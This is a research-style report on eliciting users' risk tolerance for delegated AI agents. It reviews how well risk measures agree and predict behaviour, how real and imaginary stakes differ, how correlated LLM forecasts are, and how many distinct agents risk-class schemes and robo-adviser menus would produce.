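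A more useful result is that all three models overestimated, on average, the chance that the event in question would happen, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. These are old models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But a shared bias of this size would matter for decisions with only two answers. With thresholds spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80, as in the earlier example, a 10-point error in the shared estimate can cause a third of the agents to make the wrong decision.

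People's forecasts vary much more than models' forecasts. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions from a survey of American retail investors and told each to answer as such an investor. For the US stock market's average yearly return over the next ten years, people's forecasts averaged 7.1% and models' forecasts 6.8%, but the standard deviation was 3.96 percentage points among people and 0.87 among models. The researchers set the models' randomness as low as possible, so the models' spread reflects differences between models more than variation within one.

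Some of the spread among people is noise, and the earlier Vanguard survey by Giglio and colleagues helps estimate how much. Its ten-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 3.85 points, and lasting differences between individuals explained 45% of the variation among people who answered repeatedly. If that share holds for the whole sample, lasting disagreement has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, still three times the spread among the models.

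Vanguard's clients also disagreed about how likely a crash was. On average, they put the chance that shares would lose more than 30% in the next year at 5.3%, but at least a quarter of responses were zero and a tenth were 10% or more. Two clients with the same tolerance for risk could reasonably want very different portfolios if one thinks a crash is impossible. Agents that share one estimate of the chance of a crash would treat those two clients alike.

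Models can produce more varied opinions when they are given their users' past opinions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes simulated finance chiefs based on real executives who had taken part in a long-running survey. The simulated executives' optimism about the economy varied about 0.75 times as much as the real executives'. For executives answering the survey for the first time, the ratio was only 0.26, probably because the model had their jobs and backgrounds but no earlier answers to draw on.

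### Agents that differ only in their risk setting

None of these experiments gave agents on the same model different risk settings and measured their beliefs separately from their choices. The nearest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who had five small models each judge pairs of answers in two ways, by picking the better one directly and by rating both and comparing the ratings. The correlation between a model's errors under the two methods was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors on one set of questions, but 0.19 higher on another. Changing the instructions can change which mistakes a weak model makes, but not reliably. These instructions also changed how the model reached its judgement, whereas a risk setting should change only what the agent does with that judgement.

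If a risk setting does not change agents' beliefs, the measured correlations suggest that a population of agents with different risk settings would contain little independent judgement. At a correlation of 0.48, the average error of a million agents varies as much as that of about two independent agents. At 0.56, the equivalent is 1.8 agents. Those figures are for agents on different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured a lower equivalent, 1.4, for ten agents on one model. Different risk settings would change how much each user loses from the shared errors, but would not make the errors less alike.

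A developer could check whether the risk settings affect agents' beliefs by asking every agent to estimate the odds before it decides. If the settings work as intended, the estimates should be about the same for cautious and bold users, while the decisions differ. If the estimates also differ, for instance because agents with cautious users overstate the danger, choices will look less correlated, but some users will be acting on worse information.

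## Do different measures of a person's risk tolerance agree?

Different measures of a person's risk tolerance agree only weakly. A developer can measure it with a question, a set of lotteries or a list of habits, and a user who looks bold on one measure is only slightly more likely than other users to look bold on another. The developer's choice of measure would therefore strongly affect which users end up with bold agents.

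### The main instruments

The shortest instrument is a single question about how willing someone is to take risks, answered on a scale from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The economist Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans this question, and Clatterbuck and colleagues chose it for sorting users into risk classes. An answer of 7 indicates more risk tolerance than an answer of 4, but it does not give a γ, so the developer still has to decide which gambles an agent should accept for a user who answers 7.

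Holt and Laury's list of ten lottery pairs does give a range for γ. In every row, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, while the riskier option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of paying the higher prize, which rises from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10. Most people start with A and switch to B further down, and a later switch means more risk aversion. These are the ranges under the utility formula used for Thoma's lottery:

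| First row with B chosen | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Implied γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.49 to −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.68 to 0.97 |

A risk-neutral person switches in row 5, where B first pays more on average. If someone switches in row 6 instead, turning B down in row 5 implies a γ of at least 0.15, and accepting it in row 6 implies a γ of at most 0.41. Even a perfectly honest answer therefore leaves some decisions open. Thoma's choice between £100 and an even chance of £300 depends on whether γ is above or below 0.37, so an agent that knew only that its user had switched in row 6 could not tell which option to take.

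Row 10 offers a sure $2.00 (option A) or a sure $3.85 (option B), so anyone who picks A there has probably misunderstood the list. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that such lists are demanding and that the order of the rows may sway people's choices.

Dohmen and colleagues also used a single investment task. Respondents imagine winning €100,000 and choose how much to invest, in steps of €20,000, in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value in two years. Under the same utility formula, and counting only the winnings as wealth, someone who would ideally invest €40,000 has a γ of about 1.24, and anyone with a γ of 0.5 or less would invest everything. The task therefore cannot distinguish between many people whom the lottery list can, because everyone in the range Holt and Laury considered typical, 0.3 to 0.5, would give the same answer.

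Financial firms usually prefer questionnaires with several items. In *Risk Profiling and Tolerance*, Klement (2018) tested one version that asks respondents to imagine they put half their savings into a share that then fell 10% in a month, and to choose whether to buy more, do nothing or sell. John Grable and Ruth Lytton built a widely used questionnaire by collecting more than 100 items from earlier research and keeping 50 for further development. Kuzniak (2015) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77 for the resulting scale among 160,279 respondents. Alpha estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that is not random error, from how closely people's answers to different items correlate. It uses answers from only one sitting, so it cannot show whether people would give the same answers a year later.

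Other researchers ask about habits instead of attitudes, such as how many times someone drank alcohol in the past week. The answers depend on opportunity as well as risk tolerance, since someone without a car will have no dangerous driving of their own to report, however much risk they tolerate.

### Investor questionnaires

In 2003, Kenneth Yook and Robert Everett gave six standard questionnaires to the same investors. The correlations between the scores were low, according to *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019).

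This is unsurprising given how much firms' questionnaires vary. Klement describes a 2005 review by Rice of 131 questionnaires from American investment firms and advisers, each with between 1 and 49 questions. In 11% of them, investors just picked their own risk profile or portfolio. When Rice gave the most cautious answer to every question, the recommended share of equities ranged from 0% to 70%. This spread is a different problem from low correlation, because two firms could rank all their clients in the same order and still give the most cautious client very different portfolios.

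Many questionnaires also measure things other than risk tolerance. Grable (2017), in *Financial Risk Tolerance*, objects to questions about a client's time horizon, cash needs or economic expectations. An adviser may need this information, but it has little to do with willingness to risk a loss. Questions about expectations are a particular problem for delegated agents because the answers mix beliefs with risk attitude. An investor who would sell after a 10% fall may dislike risk, or may expect the price to keep falling. An agent that treats the answer as a sign of high γ would make a pessimist's portfolio permanently cautious.

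The US Survey of Consumer Finances has a similar weakness. Its single risk-tolerance question offers four answers. Three pair a level of risk with a matching level of return, and the fourth is to take no financial risks. Yao and Hanna's *National Distribution of Investment Risk Tolerance* reports that 39.8% of respondents chose the fourth in 2001. Some of them may have been willing to take risks but doubted that the risks would pay off.

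Answers also depend on how the question states the loss. Klement randomly assigned 489 people to three versions of the falling-share question. People were typically about a third more likely to say they would sell when the question described a loss of $1 million or more on a $10 million investment than when it gave the same loss as a percentage. Those who saw the $1 million version were still more likely to say they would sell after he allowed for age, gender, income and education. The questionnaires in Rice's review all used percentages or small sums, so they may overstate investors' risk tolerance.

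### A comparison of 358 measures

The largest comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers far more than investing. It combined data on 579,114 people from 33 long-running survey panels that had questioned the same people more than once, and sorted 358 measures into three categories. Propensity measures are self-descriptions, such as the 0 to 10 question. Frequency measures are reports of habits. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

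To estimate reliability, the researchers looked at how the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores declined as the gap between them grew. Their model is:

correlation after t years = reliability × (1 − c × (1 − s^t))

Here c is the share of the reliable variation that can change over time, and s is how much of that changeable part carries over from one year to the next. With no time between two measurements, their correlation equals the reliability. If reliability were 0.61, c were 0.5 and s were 0.9, the correlation would fall to 0.49 after five years. The model therefore separates real changes in people from random error in the measure.

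| Category | Reliability | 95% interval | Average correlation between measures in the category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.20 |

On these figures, about three-quarters of the variation in scores on a typical behavioural task is random error. Frequency measures vary widely around their average, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour.

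Agreement between measures, known as convergent validity, was low. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17, and pairs from different categories averaged about 0.1 or less. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.17 means that a user in the bolder half on one measure has about a 55% chance of being in the bolder half on another, compared with 50% by chance.

The low agreement among the behavioural tasks is more striking because they covered only 4 of the 14 areas of life in the data, all related to money. The propensity measures covered 9 and still agreed with each other twice as well.

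### How much is random error?

Bagaïni and colleagues reject poor reliability as the main cause of the disagreement, although unreliable measures cannot agree closely even if they measure the same thing. They tested which features of a pair of measures predicted how well the two agreed. Together, the features explained 27.6% of the variation in agreement. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life accounted for 11.2 percentage points, and whether they belonged to the same category accounted for 7.5. The pair's average reliability accounted for less than 1. If poor reliability were the main cause, more reliable pairs should have agreed noticeably better.

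This test shows why some pairs agree better than others. It does not show how well they would agree without random error. A standard correction, set out by Zhu, Shou and Smithson (2025), in *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, gives an estimate:

corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Applying it to the averages from Bagaïni and colleagues gives these results:

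| Pair of measures | Measured | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Propensity and frequency | at most about 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Propensity and behavioural | at most about 0.1 | 0.26 |

The corrections are rough because reliability varies within each category, but they still support Bagaïni and colleagues' conclusion in the most important case, the comparison between self-descriptions and reported habits. Both are fairly reliable, yet they barely agree, and removing the random error would hardly increase their agreement.

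The evidence on behavioural tasks is mixed. The corrected figure of 0.80 suggests that they might largely measure the same thing, though imprecisely. But Zhu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Renato Frey and colleagues in which eight behavioural tasks had correlations below 0.10 with one another, although people's scores on the same task six months apart correlated at 0.29 to 0.63. Even if every task had the lowest of those reliabilities, correcting for unreliability would raise a correlation of 0.10 only to 0.34. The tasks in that study may have been more varied than those that large survey panels tend to use.

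Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether reducing random error improves agreement. Their tasks measured attitudes to uncertain odds, which differ slightly from attitudes to known odds and which other studies have found less stable. Forecasters either gave a vague range for the chance of winning $100 or contradicted each other. Participants compared the uncertain bet with various sure sums until they found one they valued equally, then did the same with bets whose odds were known. They also chose directly between the vague forecasts and the contradictory ones.

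In one experiment, 366 people did each task once, and 268 of them repeated the tasks about nine days later. Correlations between the sure-sum and known-odds tasks were only 0.05 to 0.17. Retest correlations were 0.50 to 0.56 for the sure-sum task but only 0.20 to 0.24 for the known-odds task.

In the next experiment, each participant did seven versions of every task, and the researchers averaged the answers. The known-odds task's retest correlations rose to 0.50–0.61, and its correlations with the sure-sum task rose to 0.36–0.46 for gambling and 0.49–0.67 for medical decisions. Direct choices between the two kinds of forecast still agreed poorly with both tasks. The experiment also used new participants and a wider range of odds, so repetition may not explain all the improvement. The known-odds and sure-sum tasks both have people home in on a point of indifference, and any habits in how people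 do this would make the two tasks' results more alike.

Developers could copy this method, but users would have to tolerate a longer survey. The researchers expected it to take 23 minutes, compared with 7 for the shorter one.

### One trait, several traits or bad tests?

Some researchers doubt that risk tolerance is a single trait. Bagaïni and colleagues think it is too soon to decide, but their results make them question whether the different measures capture the same thing. People may also mean different things by risk. Zhu and colleagues cite suggestions that the general question makes people think of everyday recklessness, while lottery tasks concern only the spread of payoffs. Reported habits also reflect other influences, such as addiction. A heavy smoker who insures everything is not necessarily inconsistent, if smoking reflects dependence and insurance reflects worry about money.

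Dohmen and colleagues' results instead suggest a general trait with separate parts for different areas of life. They asked people to rate their willingness to take risks in general and in their careers, sport and leisure, driving, health and finances. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that the correlations between these ratings were about 0.5, and that a single component, a weighted sum of the ratings, explained about 60% of the variation. The second figure follows almost directly from the first. If k ratings all have correlation r with each other, the largest component explains (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of their variation, which is 58% for six ratings with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 17% for six unrelated ratings.

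The same people gave all these ratings on the same kind of scale, so someone who tends to choose high numbers will look bold in every area even if they aren't. But there is also evidence for a general trait that doesn't rely on self-ratings. Zhu and colleagues describe a study by Xu and colleagues in which risk preferences about money and about medical treatment correlated at 0.48 to 0.54. That is close to the highest value one could expect, since the same preferences had retest correlations of 0.46 to 0.61.

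People could also have a general risk tolerance that laboratory tasks measure badly. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a tightly structured task may leave little room for personality, that poor numeracy may affect the answers, and that a few choices between lotteries contain less information than a person's memory of many past decisions. Results in a Global Risk Institute report fit this explanation: answers to survey questions about risk correlated highly with each other, while tasks with real payments agreed less well. But people can misjudge themselves in the same way every time, so reliable self-descriptions may still be inaccurate. Whether self-descriptions deserve more trust than tasks depends on how well they predict the risks people actually take.

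A person's score on one type of measure gives little information about their score on another, and no version of the single-trait view fits all of this evidence. Flawed laboratory tasks cannot explain why self-descriptions disagree with reported habits. A general trait probably accounts for part of what people say about themselves, but Dohmen's general component comes entirely from self-descriptions.

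In their 2014 review of the experiments, Holt and Laury were most troubled that different methods rank people's risk tolerance differently. If a method made everyone look more cautious by the same amount, a developer could subtract the difference, but that would not correct the ranking. Sorting people into broad categories does not solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Grüner and colleagues that classified people as risk averse, risk neutral or risk seeking using the general question, Holt and Laury's list and another lottery task. Any two of the methods put only 55–56% of people in the same category. Two unrelated measures would agree on 48.5% of people if each labelled 65% risk averse, 20% risk neutral and 15% risk seeking.

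Measures agree better when they concern the same area of life, which supports Clatterbuck and colleagues' recommendation to ask about the area in which the agent will act. Their example is someone who is happy to arrive late at the airport but very careful with a pension. An agent based on one general score would be wrong for that person in at least one of those areas.

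## Do people's answers predict the risks they take?

Across a large population, people who say they are willing to take risks do take more of them. But one person's answer only weakly predicts what that person will do, and people often overestimate how much risk they would take with large sums.

### Imaginary and real money

A developer who asks about risk tolerance at sign-up will usually ask about imaginary money. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended such questions in 1979 by assuming that people often know how they would behave in real situations. Holt and Laury tested this assumption in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) with their list of ten lottery pairs.

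Their 212 participants were mostly students, with some business school faculty. All completed the list for real payoffs of a few dollars, and the researchers paid out one row chosen at random. Then 130 of them completed it for imaginary payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as high, followed by real payoffs of the same size. Others faced only the imaginary or only the real version at 20 times the original stakes. At 90 times the stakes, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Participants had to give up their winnings from the first round to enter the round with high real stakes, and nobody declined.

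A risk-neutral person would choose the safe option four times. These are the average numbers of safe choices:

| Size of payoffs | Imaginary money | Real money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 5.2 |
| 20 times | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 7.2 |

People became much more cautious when real payoffs grew, but hardly changed their choices when imaginary ones did. At the highest real stakes, 6 of 18 people turned down a 90% chance of $346.50 for an option that paid either $180 or $144.

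Those stakes are close to the ones in Thoma's choice between £100 and an even chance of £300, where an agent takes the £100 if its γ is above about 0.37. People typically make five safe choices when the money is imaginary, which implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.41, so an agent fitted to those answers might well gamble. With real money they typically make seven, and an agent fitted to those choices would take the £100 because its γ would be 0.68 to 0.97.

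Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that participants always faced the high real stakes after the other lists, which might have influenced their choices. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury gave separate groups of students one list each. Raising the stakes 20-fold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. Later experiments by others have had mixed results, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

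People's choices varied about as much with imaginary money as with real money. In the original experiment, when the stakes were multiplied by 20, the number of safe choices had a standard deviation of about 1.7 with imaginary money and 1.6 with real money. Agents fitted to answers about imaginary money would therefore vary about as much as their users, but would take too much risk on average.

A developer could not correct this by making every agent more cautious by the same amount. Of the 93 people who made both sets of choices at that level, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 made the same number of safe choices and 7 were less cautious. Some of these changes were probably random, since only about half of participants made the same number of safe choices when they repeated the low-stakes list. But those who changed on the repeated list did so almost equally in both directions, whereas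 most changes with real money were toward caution.

Holt and Laury also fitted a formula to the choices with real money, in which risk aversion rises with the payoff x in dollars:

γ = 0.269 + 0.0212 × x^0.731

This gives a γ of about 0.30 at $2 and 1.21 at $180. The formula matches choices over payoffs of up to a few hundred dollars, but a developer could not use it for a pension. At $100,000 it gives a γ of 96, which would lead an agent to put less than 2% of savings in shares, given the expected return and volatility used earlier for Merton's formula.

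The earlier example of bets on 5% or 50% of a user's savings showed that differences in risk attitude matter most when the stakes are large. Answers about imaginary money are probably least accurate for these high-stakes decisions.

### The German survey and lottery

The strongest evidence for questionnaires comes from Dohmen, Falk and colleagues' *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2009). They took the general risk question from their survey of about 22,000 Germans, asked it of another 450 people at home, and compared the answers with paid choices the same people made.

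These 450 people answered the question first. More than 20 minutes and 85 questions later, they made a series of choices between a sure sum and Thoma's gamble in euros, an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure sum rose from zero to €190 in steps of €10. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the result of one of these choices, picked at random.

For each extra point on the 0 to 10 scale, people on average required about €6 more to give up the gamble. This estimate was five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was still about €4 after the researchers allowed for gender, age, height, income, education, health and other characteristics. The answer therefore contains information that a developer could not get from a user's profile.

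But people who gave the same answer still switched at very different sums, with a standard deviation of about €65, compared with €67 for the whole group. The answer explains only about 5% of the variation. Someone who answers 8 will hold out for more money than someone who answers 2 about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the answers had no predictive value. Dohmen and colleagues conclude that the question predicts lottery behaviour quite well. That conclusion is reasonable for research on population averages, but the question does not predict well enough to set one user's agent accurately.

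The answer may seem less predictive than it is because the lottery is an unreliable measure of how people usually choose. If the lottery is as unreliable as the average behavioural task in Bagaïni and colleagues' review, the answer would explain about 22% of the variation in people's usual choices, as opposed to their choices on that day.

A weak question also limits how varied the agents can be. If a developer gives each agent the switching point that best fits its user's answer, the agents' switching points will have a standard deviation of about €16, compared with €67 among the users. If switching points are normally distributed and the sure sum rises from €10 below the average switching point to €10 above it, about 12% of people will switch from the gamble to the sure money, compared with 48% of the fitted agents. Agents that all used the average as their default would all switch. The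 developer could exaggerate the differences between agents to make them as varied as people, but many users would then get an agent that is much too bold or too cautious for them.

Dohmen and colleagues also compared the survey answers with risks people took in their own lives. The table shows how much more common each behaviour was among people who scored one standard deviation higher (about 2.4 points on the general question), after adjusting for age, gender, height, income, wealth and parents' education.

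| Behaviour | Share of people | General question | Question about the same area of life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household owns shares | 34% | +2.9 points | +11.7 points |
| Plays sport at least monthly | 66% | +6.1 points | +14.3 points |
| Self-employed | 8% | +2.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Smokes | 29% | +3.7 points | +6.0 points |

The general question was associated with all four behaviours, as were the questions about driving, careers and health. The question about the matching area was the best predictor of each behaviour. Willingness to take financial risks had no clear connection with smoking. Responses to the imaginary €100,000 investment also predicted share ownership, but not smoking or self-employment.

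Even the better questions leave much uncertainty about individuals. Someone one standard deviation above average in willingness to take financial risks has roughly a 46% chance of living in a household that owns shares, so the best guess is still that the household owns none. Adding the financial question raises McFadden's pseudo-R², a standard measure of how well a model fits yes-or-no outcomes, by about 4 percentage points for share ownership. For smoking, the general question adds about 0.5 points and the health question about 1.3.

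These associations do not establish that the answers predict future choices, because people described their attitudes and their behaviour in the same survey. Some may have called themselves willing to take financial risks because they already owned shares. Playing any sport once a month involves little risk, and people who never play may have given a low answer about sport because they don't play. Better evidence comes from a study by Caliendo and colleagues, which Dohmen and colleagues cite. It found that people more willing to take risks were more likely to become entrepreneurs later.

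### Questionnaires and real portfolios

An investment agent must decide how much to hold in shares as well as whether to hold any. *Investor Risk Profiling*, Klement's overview for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reports that standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the variation in investors' risky assets. Even at 15%, knowing an investor's score would reduce the typical error in guessing that investor's holdings by only about 8%. Klement mainly blames questions about socio-economic circumstances and hypothetical scenarios. He expects more from information about investors' past financial decisions, their lifetime experiences and the influence of family, friends and advisers.

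Investors' portfolios may not reflect what they wanted, so a weak connection between answers and portfolios does not prove that the answers are wrong. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) studied Canadian households with financial advisers. The advisers led clients to take more risk, but tailored portfolios to individual clients only to a limited extent. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's own characteristics did, including risk tolerance, age and investment horizon. Advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted what they chose for clients. Human advisers can therefore give similar portfolios to clients with different risk tolerances, much as AI agents with one default would.

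It is harder to establish whether investors keep to their stated tolerance after losses. The automated investment service Wealthfront asks clients how they would react to large losses in a market decline, but Alsabah and colleagues doubt that the answers capture emotions people feel only when they actually lose money. They also cite studies in which investors' risk tolerance rose and fell with the market, and a report that clients of Betterment, another automated service, tended to choose riskier portfolios after strong market performance.

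On the other hand, the Vanguard clients in Giglio and colleagues' survey changed their portfolios only a little during the crash of March 2020. Either a steady tolerance for risk or inattention could explain this, and a delegated agent would not be inattentive. None of this evidence compares what individual investors said they would do after a loss with what they then did. A developer would need that comparison to judge whether to trust the answers.

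### Self-descriptions or lotteries?

Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Holt and Laury's 2014 review, which found little evidence that choices in lottery tasks explain the risks people say they take in everyday life. The review reported that questions about people's risky and safe habits had good stability and predictive power. Clatterbuck and her co-authors conclude that actual behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that general self-descriptions are more reliable than preferences among lotteries. They also expect lotteries to work less well in an AI agent's set-up process than in a laboratory, where researchers usually pay participants according to one of their choices. A developer could pay users too, but Dohmen and colleagues' procedure would cost roughly €20 per user.

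Dohmen and colleagues' results support a preference for self-descriptions, but less strongly than they may seem to. Their best evidence that the general question reflects real behaviour is that it predicts choices in a paid lottery, which is weak evidence if lotteries are a poor measure of everyday risk-taking. The question's associations with share ownership, self-employment and smoking don't depend on lotteries, but most are modest, and people reported the behaviour themselves.

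Self-descriptions may also predict behaviour better partly because they are more reliable. A measure cannot explain a larger share of the variation in behaviour than its own reliability. Bagaïni and colleagues' averages put that limit at 61% for self-descriptions and 25% for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. They note that only some measures of risk preference have been shown to be reliable or to predict behaviour. The general question explained 5% of the variation in the German lottery, so far below its limit that a more reliable version would still predict poorly.

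### When words and actions differ

Firms usually ask clients to predict their own behaviour, but an agent needs instructions. Suppose an investor says she would keep her shares through a 30% fall, then wants to sell after a 15% fall. Her answer was wrong as a prediction, but she may have meant it as an instruction because she expected to panic. In that case, an agent that sold would have failed her.

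Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preferences: stated preferences, which people report; revealed preferences, which best explain what they do; and deep preferences, which would best satisfy their lasting values. They leave open whether an agent should act as its user would or as its user thinks it should, and suggest the answer may depend on the agent's role. An assistant that represents its user in negotiations has a strong reason to copy the user's behaviour, but someone who delegates investing may want an agent that behaves better than they do.

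Even preferences that a person holds consistently can conflict with each other. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe a client who dislikes risk in each short-term investment and also dislikes risk to the amount she will have at retirement. If she always chooses the safest investment, her savings will probably grow much less than they would in a mixed portfolio. Both attitudes are cautious, so an agent could not learn which one to follow from a more accurate measurement of her general risk tolerance.

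Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a practical scheme in which the agent starts from the user's self-description and adjusts as it observes the user's choices. If the choices clash badly with the description, the agent may move the user to a different risk class. This would defeat the purpose for an investor who had asked the agent to keep her from panicking, because her panicked choices would override her request. They also suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a particular trade, which could help distinguish a lapse from a real preference. People may be satisfied with a reckless trade because it made money, but asking before the result is known would reduce that problem.

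Alsabah and colleagues model an investor whose choices vary around her true risk preferences because of stress, lack of discipline and passing emotions. An automated adviser sometimes asks her to choose a portfolio, learns her average risk aversion and invests accordingly. In simulations based on US business cycles, the adviser served her preferences better than she did herself, even when choosing a portfolio took her no time or effort. This comparison depends on what counts as a mistake. The model allows true risk aversion to differ between good and bad markets, so if an investor always becomes more cautious in a downturn, it treats that caution as her preference and the adviser learns to follow it. A designer who considered the same caution to be panic would want the adviser to resist it.

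Whether an agent has failed therefore depends on its purpose. If it is supposed to copy its user, any difference between their choices counts against it. For an agent that is supposed to do better than its user, a fairer test is whether the user still approves of what it does after seeing both their own earlier answers and their actual choices.

Human advisers already consider more than a client's attitude to risk. *Investment Risk Profiling*, another CFA Institute guide, tells them to reconcile the client's tolerance for losses with the risk the client needs to take and can take. An agent that did this could treat two users with the same questionnaire score differently if only one could afford a large loss.

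Agents that improve on their users' behaviour could also become more alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider deep preferences the hardest to elicit, and suggest that developers serve them by limiting what agents may do. If a developer decides that people are generally too cautious about shares and corrects every agent accordingly, the agents of users who differ in caution will again share part of a default.

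## How many distinct agents would elicitation produce?

Sorting users into a few risk classes limits the number of different agents, and most users end up in the classes near the middle. If AI users answered like the German public, the five-class scheme that Clatterbuck and colleagues propose would produce about as much variety as 3.4 equally popular agents. Allowing for random error in the answers could cut that to about two.

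### Five classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues start from the general risk question and match each answer to one of five agents. They illustrate the classes by how early each agent would get its user to the airport for an international flight. The last column of the table adds the share of people who would fall into each class, based on the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), the survey that Dohmen and colleagues used. Its catalogue entry for the 2008 question, *yp/yp10*, gives the number of people who chose each answer, 19,639 in all.

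| Answer | Class | Arrives before the flight | Share of Germans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours | 9.9% |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours | 27.2% |
| 4–6 | Default (average aversion) | 3 hours | 41.6% |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours | 18.0% |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour | 3.2% |

To make the classes work outside airports, the developer uses expert judgement or data to label possible actions from extremely safe to extremely risky. The safest label could go to the action chosen by assuming an outcome in the worst 5%, such as a journey among the slowest one in twenty.

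Clatterbuck and her co-authors prefer coarse classes because of overfitting. When answers contain a lot of random error, a finely calibrated model fits that error as well as the person's attitude to risk, so it predicts the person's later choices worse than a simpler model would. They also argue that fine distinctions aren't justified because people judge probabilities too poorly in complicated situations.

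About 42% of people fall into the default class. If the developer's default already suits an average user, answering the question won't change which agent these people get.

The chance that two randomly chosen users get the same agent is the sum of the squared shares:

0.099² + 0.272² + 0.416² + 0.180² + 0.032² ≈ 0.29

The inverse, 3.4, is the effective number of agents, meaning the number of equally popular agents that would give two users the same chance of a match. A single default has an effective number of 1.

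A separate agent for each of the eleven answers would raise the effective number to 8.1. Developers sometimes have reasons to offer fewer agents, though. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid liability for reckless agents by limiting the risk attitudes on offer. Merging the boldest class with the one below it would lower the effective number only from 3.4 to 3.3, because so few people are in the boldest class.

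The scale may cause some of the crowding in the middle. In the German data, 3,892 people chose 5, while 2,222 chose 4 and 2,060 chose 6. If 5 had been only as popular as 4 or 6, about 9% of the sample would have answered differently. Many of these people may really be average, but others probably chose the midpoint because they weren't sure.

FORS's *Risk* (2019), a data entry from the Swiss centre for social science research, gives a similar result for a much smaller sample of 405 people who answered the same question in 2016. The middle risk class has 40% of them, and the effective number is 3.6. The two bold classes have 36% of the Swiss sample, compared with 21% in Germany, so a bolder population is not necessarily a much more varied one. This matters because the first users of AI agents are likely to be younger than average, and Dohmen and colleagues found that unwillingness to take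 risks increases strongly with age.

Classes based on lottery choices could be even more uneven. Suppose a developer offered one agent each for risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving users. In Holt and Laury's experiments, the shares of these groups ranged from 56%, 29% and 15% to 81%, 13% and 6%, which would give effective numbers of 2.4 and 1.5. Participants were more cautious when large sums of real money were at stake, so 1.5 is probably the better estimate for important decisions. The developer could recover some variety by splitting the risk-averse group, whose members range from slightly to extremely cautious.

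### The menus of automated investment advisers

Automated investment advisers (robo-advisers) already sort clients into a few categories. A brochure from Vanguard (2024) lists five risk attitudes, from very conservative to very aggressive. Clients are matched to one through what Vanguard's *How do I get started?* calls a "quick 3-question risk survey". The service then combines the attitude with the client's age, savings and retirement plans, so two clients in one category can still get different portfolios. Wealthfront's *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?* likewise says that it asks only as many questions as it needs for an accurate result, though Wealthfront also checks whether the answers are consistent and whether the client can afford to take risks.

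Most robo-advisers choose from a small number of portfolios. In *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, Boreiko and Massarotti (2020) studied 53 robo-advisers and found an average of 7.7 model portfolios in Germany and 6.2 in the United States. In *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) used software to fill in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisers with every combination of answers, collecting about 243,000 recommendations. Twelve of the advisers had ten or fewer portfolios, and the full range was 3 to 76.

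The number of portfolios on a menu overstates its variety, just as the number of classes does. At the adviser with three portfolios, half of all answer combinations led to the most cautious one and a quarter to each of the others. If clients were equally likely to give every combination, the effective number of portfolios would be 2.7. Real clients probably give some combinations far more often than others, which could lower the figure. Advisers also recommend extreme portfolios less often than moderate ones, and only five of the 16 ever recommend holding no bonds. Scherer and Lehner see this as protection against lawsuits.

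These services respond to what clients tell them. Questions about risk aversion influenced the recommendation most at 12 of the 16 advisers, and at three they determined it completely. On average, a client's answers explained about 82% of the variation in how much an adviser recommended putting into risky assets. Foerster and colleagues found that personal characteristics explained only 12% among clients of human advisers in Canada. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers every possible set of answers and the second covers real clients, but the gap is large enough to suggest that software follows clients' answers much more closely than human advisers do.

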